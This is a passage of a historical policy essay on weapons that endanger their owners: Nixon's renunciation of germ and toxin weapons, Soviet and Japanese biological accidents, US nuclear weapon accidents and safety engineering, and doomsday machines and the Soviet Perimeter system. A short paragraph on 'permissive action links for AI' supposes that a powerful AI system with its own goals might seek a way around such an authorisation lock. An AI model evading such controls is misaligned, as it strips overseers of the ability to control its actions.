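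But when officials called germs uncontrollable, they were usually arguing that germs made poor weapons. The National Security Council staff listed uncontrollability alongside unreliability, delay and the existence of nuclear weapons, and concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Even when Kissinger asked about an epidemic, he asked about its spread towards the Soviet bloc, not towards American soldiers.

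Delay was a serious drawback of germ weapons. DuBridge pointed out that an attack might take two weeks to be noticed and the reply another two weeks to work. Nuclear weapons would be faster and more certain in a strategic war, and the army had nerve gas for the battlefield. Mauroni regards this redundancy as a popular but insufficient explanation for the renunciation, because a country without germ weapons might have to escalate to nuclear weapons after a germ attack. Wheeler made the same point at the meeting. The point would have been more persuasive if a reply in kind had been practical, but the staff summary had already described such a reply as too late and too feeble to achieve anything.

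The political reasons were stronger still. The staff thought the political damage from a full germ arsenal "unacceptable" and saw no benefit to offset it. Laird complained that opponents of germ warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, and told the meeting that the country was close to losing its ability to wage chemical warfare. He therefore wanted to separate the two programmes and give up only germs, and Nixon did so. The United States renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept nearly all of its nerve gas for retaliation, and it went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

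Danger to Americans probably did not drive the decision to renounce germ weapons, because the sheep at Dugway and the soldiers on Okinawa were victims of nerve gas, which Nixon kept. The Pentagon valued nerve gas and responded to the accidents by trying to reduce the danger. The army agreed to take its chemical stocks off Okinawa, and officials put their hopes in "binary" shells, which hold two fairly harmless ingredients that combine into nerve gas only after firing.

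Another argument came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had an office next to Kissinger's and often had lunch with him. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled a colonel at Fort Detrick telling him in 1963 that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to get rid of it, because a country that could afford hydrogen bombs gained nothing by showing others how to kill a city's population cheaply.

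Meselson put this argument to Kissinger in a series of papers. The options paper mentions that a limited arsenal would be cheap to build, but does not list Meselson's argument among the objections to germ weapons. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer states that germ weapons were not worth the effort, even though the American trials had suggested that they were.

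The best evidence that fear of an epidemic moved Nixon personally is a second-hand story, now more than fifty years old. Meselson gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal organism from space, and Kissinger passed it to the president. Kissinger later told Meselson that it had made a big impression. The story is weak evidence, but it fits the tone of the public statement better than anything in the minutes does.

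Timing also counts against uncontrollability as the main reason. The trials of the 1960s had, if anything, made the weapons more predictable, and American scientists had not discovered any alarming new property of germs in 1969. The politics, however, had changed. The protests over Vietnam, the accidents with nerve gas and the British treaty proposal all came within about two years. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

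The United States gave up its germ weapons even though it suspected that the Soviet Union had some, and it said it would do so whether or not other countries followed. Fear of retaliation, a leading explanation for why countries have refrained from using gas, had little to do with the decision.

### Toxins, which cannot spread

The announcement left it unclear whether toxins counted as germ weapons or chemical ones. Toxins come from living things but are lifeless and cannot multiply, so a patient with botulinum poisoning infects nobody. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon on toxins described them as "non-epidemic". If uncontrollable spread was the real objection to germs, the government had no reason to treat toxins differently from nerve gas.

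The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins. The State Department wanted to give them all up, because the military need was doubtful and keeping them would be politically damaging. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would ban toxins made from bacteria but allow identical ones made by chemical synthesis. He did not want to rule out a weapon that might prove useful, and he feared that renouncing one chemical would lead people to ask why the country kept the others. In February 1970 Nixon rejected the compromise and renounced toxins however they were made.

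Meselson had written a paper on this too, mostly about technical matters. In a section on the president's authority and credibility, he quoted a newspaper's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) According to Meselson, Kissinger said afterwards that this section was the only one that mattered to the president.

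The government gave up toxins even though they posed no danger of contagion. The comparison with germs is imperfect, because Nixon might never have considered toxins if he had not renounced germs three months earlier, and the toxin decision was partly meant to protect the earlier one from ridicule. The two weapons were also linked in practice, since a factory that made toxins could make germs. Still, military value predicts the government's choices better than controllability does. The government renounced germs and toxins, which it considered of little use, and kept nerve gas, which it considered useful.

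Over the next three years the army destroyed its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had defied the order and kept its own small collection. Wampler lists anthrax and smallpox among its contents, so the agency had apparently kept a contagious disease after the president renounced germ weapons for fear of epidemics.

### A treaty without inspectors

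After giving up its own germ weapons, the United States had good reason to want other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ and toxin weapons. They may keep germs for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. The convention was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

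The Americans understood this weakness from the beginning. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States could not find out whether a country was producing germs. Kissinger added that, without an intrusive inspection, it would be harder still to tell whether a plant was making germs for attack or for defence. The government could accept such a treaty because it had already decided to give up the weapons, so signing required very little more of it.

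Later attempts to add inspections failed. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft protocol, citing doubts that inspection would work and concern for defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson, who had served on an American delegation to the talks, blames the drug industry's lobbyists for the objection about commercial secrets and thinks the lobbyists never asked the companies. The head of the drug company Merck told Meselson, when asked, that he would welcome visits to his factories, but by then the United States had already pulled out.

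### The Soviet programme

The American record contains no weapon that was both highly valued and hard to control, but the Soviet Union had one in smallpox. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its germ programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, later wrote in a memoir that the country stockpiled plague and produced smallpox by the ton for missiles aimed at distant cities. Outsiders have not been able to check all of his account.

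In the history that Tucker reviews, Regis argues that fear of a boomerang effect cannot explain why countries have not used germ weapons, because bombers and missiles can deliver them far away. This is largely right for anthrax, but with smallpox distance only delays the danger, since an infected traveller can carry the virus home.

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. A Soviet general later said that the first patient, a member of a research ship's crew, had caught it from an open-air weapons test on a nearby island. Some specialists doubt this account. If it is true, the Soviet Union had infected its own civilians with a contagious weapon and still went on to expand its germ weapons programme in the 1970s.

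The accident at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 is much better documented. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory and drifted south-east over a residential district. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first thought that explanation plausible, but in 1992 he took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. At least 66 people died. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any germ weapons programme of the Cold War.

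The people at risk were workers and ordinary residents, and the officials in charge of the programme knew that the laboratory was making anthrax. The accident led the Soviet authorities to move production to Stepnogorsk, a more remote site in Kazakhstan, and build a larger plant there, but they did not end the programme. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that it had continued throughout. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak.

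Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler thinks the CIA's secret collection and the vague boundary of defensive research contributed to this suspicion. But the collection became public only in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun. The lack of inspections also made cheating easy, and a large organisation with its own laboratories and budgets had an interest in continuing the work. The danger to Soviet citizens did not outweigh these motives.

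In 1969 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union's own vulnerability to weigh heavily against its starting a germ war. This may have been right, since Moscow never started one. Fear of the consequences could have discouraged the use of germ weapons but not their production.

### Japan's reported losses in 1942

The largest reported case of an army being infected by germs it had spread occurred in China. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, ran Unit 731, a secret establishment in Manchuria that grew lethal bacteria and tested them on prisoners. In 1940 the unit's aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns, causing outbreaks. During a 1942 campaign in the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi, Japanese units contaminated wells, food and villages with cholera and other diseases. Japanese infantry then reportedly moved into the same area, where more than 10,000 of them fell ill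 and over 1,700 died, mainly of cholera.

These figures come from a single Japanese prisoner whom the Americans questioned later in the war. He said he had seen the numbers at a headquarters in Nanjing and thought the true ones were higher, because officers tended to understate bad news. He was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own side. But cholera was common in wartime China, and nobody can now say how many of the soldiers caught it from Japanese germs and how many from ordinary dirty water. It seems reasonable to believe that the Japanese infected some of their own soldiers, and to treat the totals with caution.

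The infantry had apparently received no warning. Ishii lost command of Unit 731 that summer, and some historians suspect the losses were connected to his removal, but the unit continued its work and he was back in charge by 1945. As at Sverdlovsk, the victims had no say in the programme.

American officials did not use this precedent in 1969. The options paper stated that, as far as anyone knew, no country had used germ weapons in modern times. Yet after the war the United States had granted Ishii immunity from prosecution in exchange for the results of his experiments.

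## Nuclear weapon accidents and the "always/never" requirement

The United States could do without germ weapons in 1969 partly because it had nuclear weapons, which also endangered their owner. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, though at least one came very close. The accidents led the government to change how it built and flew its bombs, usually years after engineers had asked for the changes. Despite the accidents, the arsenal kept growing until 1967.

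### Safety against readiness

A nuclear weapon must always work when its use is properly ordered and never detonate otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never requirement. Its two halves conflict because any device that blocks an unwanted detonation may also block a wanted one.

Suppose a bomb has one arming switch, which closes on command 99 times in 100 and closes by mistake in one crash in 100. If an engineer puts three such switches in a row, all three must close before the bomb can go off. If they fail independently, the chance that a crash closes all three is one in a million. But the chance that the bomb works when ordered falls from 99 per cent to about 97, so an air force with 1,000 bombs would have about 20 more duds.

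The armed services had experienced such failures. *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, describes early coded locks whose batteries ran down without warning, so that nobody could unlock the weapons. In the mid-1960s, a new safety mechanism in a submarine missile's warhead worked so badly that the Navy lost nearly all confidence in the warhead and eventually had to replace every one.

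Keeping bombs safe also made them slower to use. In early atomic bombs the nuclear material was a separate capsule, which the crew could insert on the way to the target. When a B-36 bomber got into trouble off British Columbia in February 1950 and dropped its bomb in the Pacific, there was no risk of a nuclear explosion. By the late 1950s the armed services feared that a surprise attack would leave no time for assembly. New "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material already inside, and their safety depended on switches.

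In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". A study the next year at Sandia, which designed the weapons' electrical and safety systems, concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready. Its probable author, a young physicist named Carl Carlson, warned that an accident might look like the start of a war. Making the bombs safer was also partly a way to keep them, because Carlson feared that public anger after an accident would lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness".

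### Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert, armed in case of a surprise attack, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains what happened to each bomb.

As the aircraft broke up, cords pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, a step that normally required a crew member. The bomb's parachute then opened, and the arming sequence ran much as it would have over a target. Only the arming switch, which was set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. The second bomb's parachute failed, so its high-voltage battery never started. It had the same type of arming switch, and the shock of hitting the ground turned the switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside. Schlosser reports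 that crews and faulty wiring had operated such switches by accident about thirty other times.

Robert McNamara, who had just become defence secretary, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, in southern Spain. Two of its four bombs hit the ground hard enough to set off their conventional explosives, which scattered plutonium over the village and its fields. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Another bomb fell into the sea and took eleven weeks to find.

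The bombs at Palomares did not produce a nuclear explosion because they were "one-point safe". A nuclear warhead contains a shell of conventional explosive that has to go off at several points at almost the same instant to squeeze the plutonium or uranium evenly. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive at a single point, the squeeze is uneven and the material flies apart before a chain reaction can build up. The conventional explosion can still scatter plutonium, as it did over the fields at Palomares.

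Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, but again there was no nuclear explosion. Clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that the government cancelled airborne alert the day after the crash, seven years after Goldsboro. By then airborne bombers were also less necessary, because missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack.

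In September 1980, a repairman doing routine maintenance on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about seventy feet down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the missile out of the ground. The Air Force recovered its nine-megaton warhead intact.

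Aircrew, repairmen and people living nearby were in the most danger, and in Spain and Greenland the people living nearby were not American. But the danger could also have reached the US government. Schlosser reports that an explosion at Goldsboro might have sent lethal fallout as far as New York, which is farther from Goldsboro than Washington is.

### Making a bomb fail safely

Sandia set up a nuclear safety department in 1968, and its engineers began to burn and crush weapon parts to see what would happen. According to Plummer and Greenwood, earlier designers had expected the accident itself to make the bomb safe, assuming that a fire would melt the solder and break the circuit. The engineers found that melted solder could reconnect the wires, and that a charred circuit board, normally an insulator, could carry current.

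By 1972 the engineers had a new scheme, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, to make the bomb behave predictably in unpredictable accidents. They enclosed the parts that set off the explosives inside a barrier that blocks electricity and other forms of energy. Energy can get in only through "strong links", rugged mechanical switches that open the path after receiving a particular pattern, often of 24 signals. The pattern is so elaborate that lightning or a loose wire is extremely unlikely to produce it. A wrong signal locks the switch in the safe position.

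No barrier can survive every fire, so the engineers also included "weak links", parts that the bomb needs in order to detonate but that fail early. One common weak link is the capacitor that stores the electricity for firing the detonators. In burning jet fuel, it melts and permanently stops working before the fire can breach the barrier. Less sensitive conventional explosives also reduced the danger of an accident scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares.

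A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops people, such as a thief or a rebellious officer, from using a weapon without authority, but it doesn't protect the weapon from fire. The United States first developed PALs for weapons stationed with its allies abroad. According to Schlosser, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

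### One in a million

Before 1968, designers commonly aimed for a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation, without saying whether they meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. The omission matters because, if each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in a given year, the chance of at least one detonation is about 1 per cent a year and about 26 per cent over thirty years.

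Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set clearer limits in 1968. They apply before the weapon receives its arming signal:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion over each weapon's lifetime |
| An accident such as a crash or fire | One in a million for each weapon exposed |

Suppose an arsenal of 10,000 weapons just meets these limits, and each weapon lasts twenty years. Normal handling then gives the whole arsenal a risk of one in two million a year. If two bombers crash each year with four bombs apiece, the eight exposed weapons add a risk of one in 125,000 a year, sixteen times as much. A 1987 Sandia history gave the overall aim as no more than one in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand or more. Even with bombs that met Walske's limits, the Air Force could have met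 this aim only by having very few accidents, so ending airborne alert was an important safety measure in itself.

The limits are also far too strict to test directly, since that would require burning a million bombs. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that engineers instead combine several safety systems and multiply their probabilities of failure. If each of two systems fails in one accident in a thousand, both should fail together in one in a million.

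This works only if the failures are independent. Suppose one crash in 20,000 is violent enough to defeat both systems at once. The risk is then at least one in 20,000, fifty times the limit, however good each system looks alone. Sandia uses different mechanisms for the two strong links to make joint failure less likely, but Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

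### Why the old bombs stayed on alert until 1990

The main account of what followed comes from two Sandia insiders. William Stevens ran the new safety department and later wrote the laboratory's history of weapon safety. Bob Peurifoy, a central figure in Schlosser's book, became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. He read the accident reports and was horrified.

Peurifoy required the new safety devices in every new design and refused to approve new bombs for the stockpile without them. The first bomb with the devices entered service in 1976. Weapons the armed services already owned were harder to change. Some of Sandia's managers objected that refitting these weapons would imply that Sandia had made mistakes and would take money from research.

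In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the government that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft should be refitted or retired. According to Stevens' history, published by the National Security Archive, the response was "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's engineers then began showing officials a board covered with burned and crushed components. Some defence officials were furious because they saw the display as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. The engineers briefed about 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990.

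In 1979 the Pentagon accepted in principle the case for changes, but would not let them interfere with buying new weapons. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. Work on changing the Mark 28, one of the most widely used bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

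Progress finally came through politicians and the press. When Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported on the safety of the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers were still carrying on alert. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, took the missile off the alert bombers in June and made the ban permanent in December.

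Most of this history comes from the people who wanted the changes, and their opponents had some reasonable arguments. Refitting just two types of bomb would have cost an estimated $360 million. The Air Force said that it had improved its fire precautions and that the remaining old weapons would soon retire anyway. Serious accidents had become much rarer after airborne alert ended. But the laboratory still could not say how likely the old weapons were to detonate in a fire, and senior officials felt free to commission more studies because no weapon had detonated accidentally.

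In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to Congress in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). They praised the armed services' professionalism but complained that serious problems had "remained unattended for so many years". About half the stockpile still lacked the new safety devices. The Pentagon's policy had been to seek the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", and the budget had favoured new weapons over repairs to old ones.

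The panel was also worried about some new weapons. In 1983 the designers of the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile had chosen a more sensitive explosive and mounted the warheads close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel asked the government to consider redesigning the missile, but the Navy kept the existing design. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a campaign group's 1995 briefing, found that most of the panel's concerns no longer applied, largely because older weapons had been retired.

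Officials had known about the weaknesses of the old bombs since at least 1974, so knowledge alone does not explain why they acted in 1990. By then the end of the Cold War was making it easier to accept a small cut in the number of missiles on alert, and newspaper coverage had made delay embarrassing. Danger to the owner did change American policy, and did so fastest where safety came with a weapon that the armed services wanted anyway.

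### What a clean record can prove

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody planned, and failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards may help, but they also add parts that can interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the view of researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and thought that good training, backup systems and a strong safety culture could make dangerous work extremely reliable. Sagan had expected the evidence to support this more optimistic view, but he found a long series of near misses.

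One of Sagan's examples is the bomber that crashed at Thule. It had been circling there to monitor an early-warning radar and help prevent false alarms, since its crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed the radar. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had detonated, American commanders would have lost contact with both and might have wrongly concluded that a war had begun.

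No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear detonation in more than eighty years. This is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the 32 American accidents had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the country would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all of them without one. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a danger thousands of times greater than Walske's limit. Confirming that limit of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

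Even the count of 32 accidents overstates the evidence, because many of the early ones involved bombs without their nuclear capsules. The details of the accidents are more informative than the total. The last safeguard at Goldsboro was a switch with a poor record, so the good outcome there is not very reassuring. We can be more confident in modern warheads, but mainly because engineers understand how they fail.

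Perrow's theory is hard to test too, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not by when. Of the 32 accidents, 31 happened by 1968, which suggests that organisations can learn, or at least that they can stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. But some mistakes since then are of the kind Perrow would expect. In 2007 the Air Force flew six missiles across the country without realising they carried nuclear warheads. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a missile silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had broken out there five days earlier. Weaver lists the causes, which included a leaking battery charger and the heavy use of duct tape.

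### Helping a rival to be safe

An accidental detonation in a rival's country could start a war by mistake, so a government may have reason to make its rival's weapons safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied when the United States did this, in cases involving the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary of the study, the outcome depended on how complicated the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

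The general idea of a coded lock is easy to share. American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs in the 1960s, and Soviet engineers could design their own without seeing an American warhead. More advanced safety devices have to fit closely around the parts that make a bomb work, so engineers can't say much about them without discussing the bomb. Sharing these devices requires long technical cooperation in which each side risks exposing its secrets. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s collapsed after members of Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs.

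The always/never conflict also complicates cooperation on safety between nuclear powers, because a country that no longer fears accidents with its own weapons can put more of them on alert. According to Weaver, studies in the mid-1990s by Sandia and a NATO workshop favoured talks on safety among the five recognised nuclear powers, but noted that safer designs might let an adversary keep its weapons more ready or more reliable.

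Ding also considers "permissive action links for AI", a phrase that suggests a lock that would let a powerful system run, or take certain actions, only with proper authority. Such a lock could stop unauthorised people, though a system with its own goals might look for a way around it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the PAL case as a reason for the United States to help keep Chinese AI safe. It adds that this help must not improve China's AI capabilities, and suggests that sharing procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents may be safer than technical cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more favourable to some technical work, particularly on ways to verify what the other side is doing.

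It is also less clear who would share AI safeguards, because private companies lead the work. The American government ran its nuclear weapons programme and supervised the safeguards, so it could decide what to tell Moscow. It has only limited direct influence over the course of AI research, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of more than sixty specialists. A government that wanted to give a rival the equivalent of a PAL might first have to get it from a company.

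## Doomsday machines and automatic retaliation

American engineers worked for decades to ensure that a nuclear weapon would never go off without a proper order. During the same years, strategists asked whether a country might be safer if its weapons would fire back even when nobody was left to give the order. An enemy could then not expect to escape retaliation by frightening or killing the country's leaders, but a false alarm could start a war that nobody could stop.

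The Soviet Union went furthest toward automatic retaliation with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which went on duty in 1985. According to the most detailed accounts, Soviet commanders considered a fully automatic system but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat works only if the other side believes it, but some threats would be foolish to carry out. Firing back will not rebuild a country's ruined cities and may provoke another attack on those still standing. An enemy who understands this may attack, expecting the survivors not to retaliate. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His remedy is for the country to make sure in advance that it cannot change its mind, as an army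 does when it burns the bridge behind it.

Suppose one country, the defender, wants to deter another, the attacker. The numbers show how good or bad each outcome is for each country.

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | −50 | +10 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −100 |

After an attack, the defender has already lost 50. If it retaliated, the attacker would fire its remaining missiles and the defender would lose another 50. A sensible defender therefore holds back. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it attacks and gains 10.

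Now suppose the defender builds a machine that retaliates automatically, and tells the attacker about it. The attacker would lose 100 by attacking, so it does not attack. The defender ends up with 0 instead of −50 because it can no longer choose to hold back.

But the machine might launch on a false alarm. Suppose the attacker gets a real opportunity only once in fifty years. Without the machine, the defender loses 50 once in fifty years, an expected loss of 1 a year. With the machine, the expected yearly loss is 100 times the yearly chance of a false launch, if a false launch leads to the same full-scale war. The machine is therefore worth having only if that chance is below 1 per cent. If the machine would kill everyone, and the defender counts that as a loss of 1,000, the chance has to be below one in a thousand. A machine at that limit would still have about a 5 per cent chance of killing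 everyone by mistake within fifty years.

The machine may also add less deterrence than it seems to. The attacker gains 10 if there is no retaliation and loses 100 if there is, so any chance of retaliation above one in eleven is enough to deter it. Angry or confused survivors might well retaliate that often without a machine. Schelling thought much of nuclear deterrence worked this way, through threats that left something to chance.

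### Kahn's doomsday machine

A doomsday machine is a device that would automatically destroy everyone, including its owner, if set conditions were met. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described one in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would build a device able to kill all human life. It would bury the device thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set the device off.

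Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. Many people in 1960 assumed that nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable, and he used the machine to show what a defence policy based on that assumption would look like. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Kahn thought the machine would seem the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, apart from problems such as coding errors, but that it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could step in to stop it.

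Replacing the computer with a human operator did not satisfy Kahn either. He doubted that the United States or its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to kill everyone.

Kahn also considered using the machine to prevent lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But he pointed out that the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list. Each side would probably use the first paragraph of its list to forbid the other to have a doomsday machine. Schelling's logic works best for whoever commits first, and is very dangerous when the two sides make commitments that cannot both be met.

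Kahn had been wary of discussing the Doomsday Machine, in case some colonel drew up an official requirement for one. To his surprise, everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender, than build one. He had also asked people to choose between a nuclear force that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and a force that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Wohlstetter reports that most chose the vulnerable force.

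Kahn compared the doomsday machine with a "homicide pact", in which each side would automatically destroy the other after an attack. Either arrangement might kill a country's people, but Kahn noticed that policy-makers minded the pact less because it spared them the "bizarre situation" of being killed by their own equipment. If he was right, governments are more reluctant to accept danger from their own weapons than equal danger from an enemy's. That would make self-endangering weapons easier to restrain than the history of gas suggests. But Kahn's evidence came from conversations about an imaginary device, which policy-makers could condemn without giving anything up.

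He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had refused mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was, and less out of disgust. He expected that other countries would eventually be rich enough to build terrible weapons and desperate enough to gamble with them.

A machine meant to deter also has to be known to the enemy. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, so it cannot deter the American general who orders an attack. The real Soviet system was also secret, which suggests that its makers had some purpose besides deterrence.

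### How Perimeter worked

According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, a single leader has the authority to order a nuclear attack in practically every nuclear-armed state. An enemy who killed that leader and cut the lines to the missiles might therefore prevent any reply. Soviet planners feared this, and they began to develop Perimeter in the mid-1970s. Their fear grew in 1983, when the United States began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They believed these missiles could reach Moscow in under ten minutes.

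Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, made the system widely known through the *New York Times* in October 1993. Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on it, described it in *C3* (2003), a book on nuclear command and control. The journalist David Hoffman drew on interviews with Yarynich and others for *The Dead Hand* (2009). Their accounts agree on the main steps:

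1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. It does nothing in peacetime.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for a while, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a small crew of officers on duty in a deep bunker.
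5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In a test in November 1984, a command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia sent a launch order to an intercontinental missile at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, and the missile took off.

Other countries worried about the same problem and relied more on people. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had a general aboard an airborne aircraft from which he could command its nuclear forces if the ground headquarters were destroyed. It also put radio transmitters on a few missiles, to broadcast orders that a commander had already given. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government.

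Perimeter was designed to fire ordinary nuclear missiles at the enemy, not to kill everyone, so it was not a doomsday machine in Kahn's sense. Smoke from such a war might still have caused famine in the Soviet Union as well. If Perimeter had fired by mistake, American retaliation would have caused much of the harm to Soviet citizens. But the error would have been in the Soviet Union's own equipment, and its leaders could have been dead or out of reach when it happened.

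### How automatic was it?

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about whether the system needed a human crew to launch. In interviews for an American government study in the early 1990s, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that would launch all the missiles automatically if it detected a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure. It would be active only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, told the same researchers that engineers had designed a fully automatic trigger but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Yarynich and Hoffman also say that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system but decided to keep people in it.

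Some of the disagreement may arise because speakers had different steps in mind. All accounts agree that once a command rocket was in the air, its signal could launch missiles without any action by the crews at their silos. They differ on whether a person had to launch the command rockets or the system could do it by itself. Yarynich's account deserves the most weight because he had worked on the system and described the steps in detail. But he too was recalling a secret programme years later, and outsiders have not been able to inspect it.

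It is also unclear how much of a safeguard Perimeter's officers were. They might have refused to fire, since killing millions of Americans would not have saved anyone at home. But they would have been sealed underground, with no superior to consult and only their instruments to rely on, and the Soviet Union had trained them for this one task. If a crew always did what its instruments indicated, Perimeter would have been automatic in practice.

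If Surikov was right, the danger to the owner changed a decision. Soviet commanders apparently knew that a machine could start a war by mistake, and they chose a design that a person could stop and left it switched off in peacetime. In the earlier example, keeping the machine off in peacetime would greatly reduce the risk from error. A machine that is on for one week a year is exposed to false alarms for only about a fiftieth of the time, though alarms and confusion are also most likely during a crisis.

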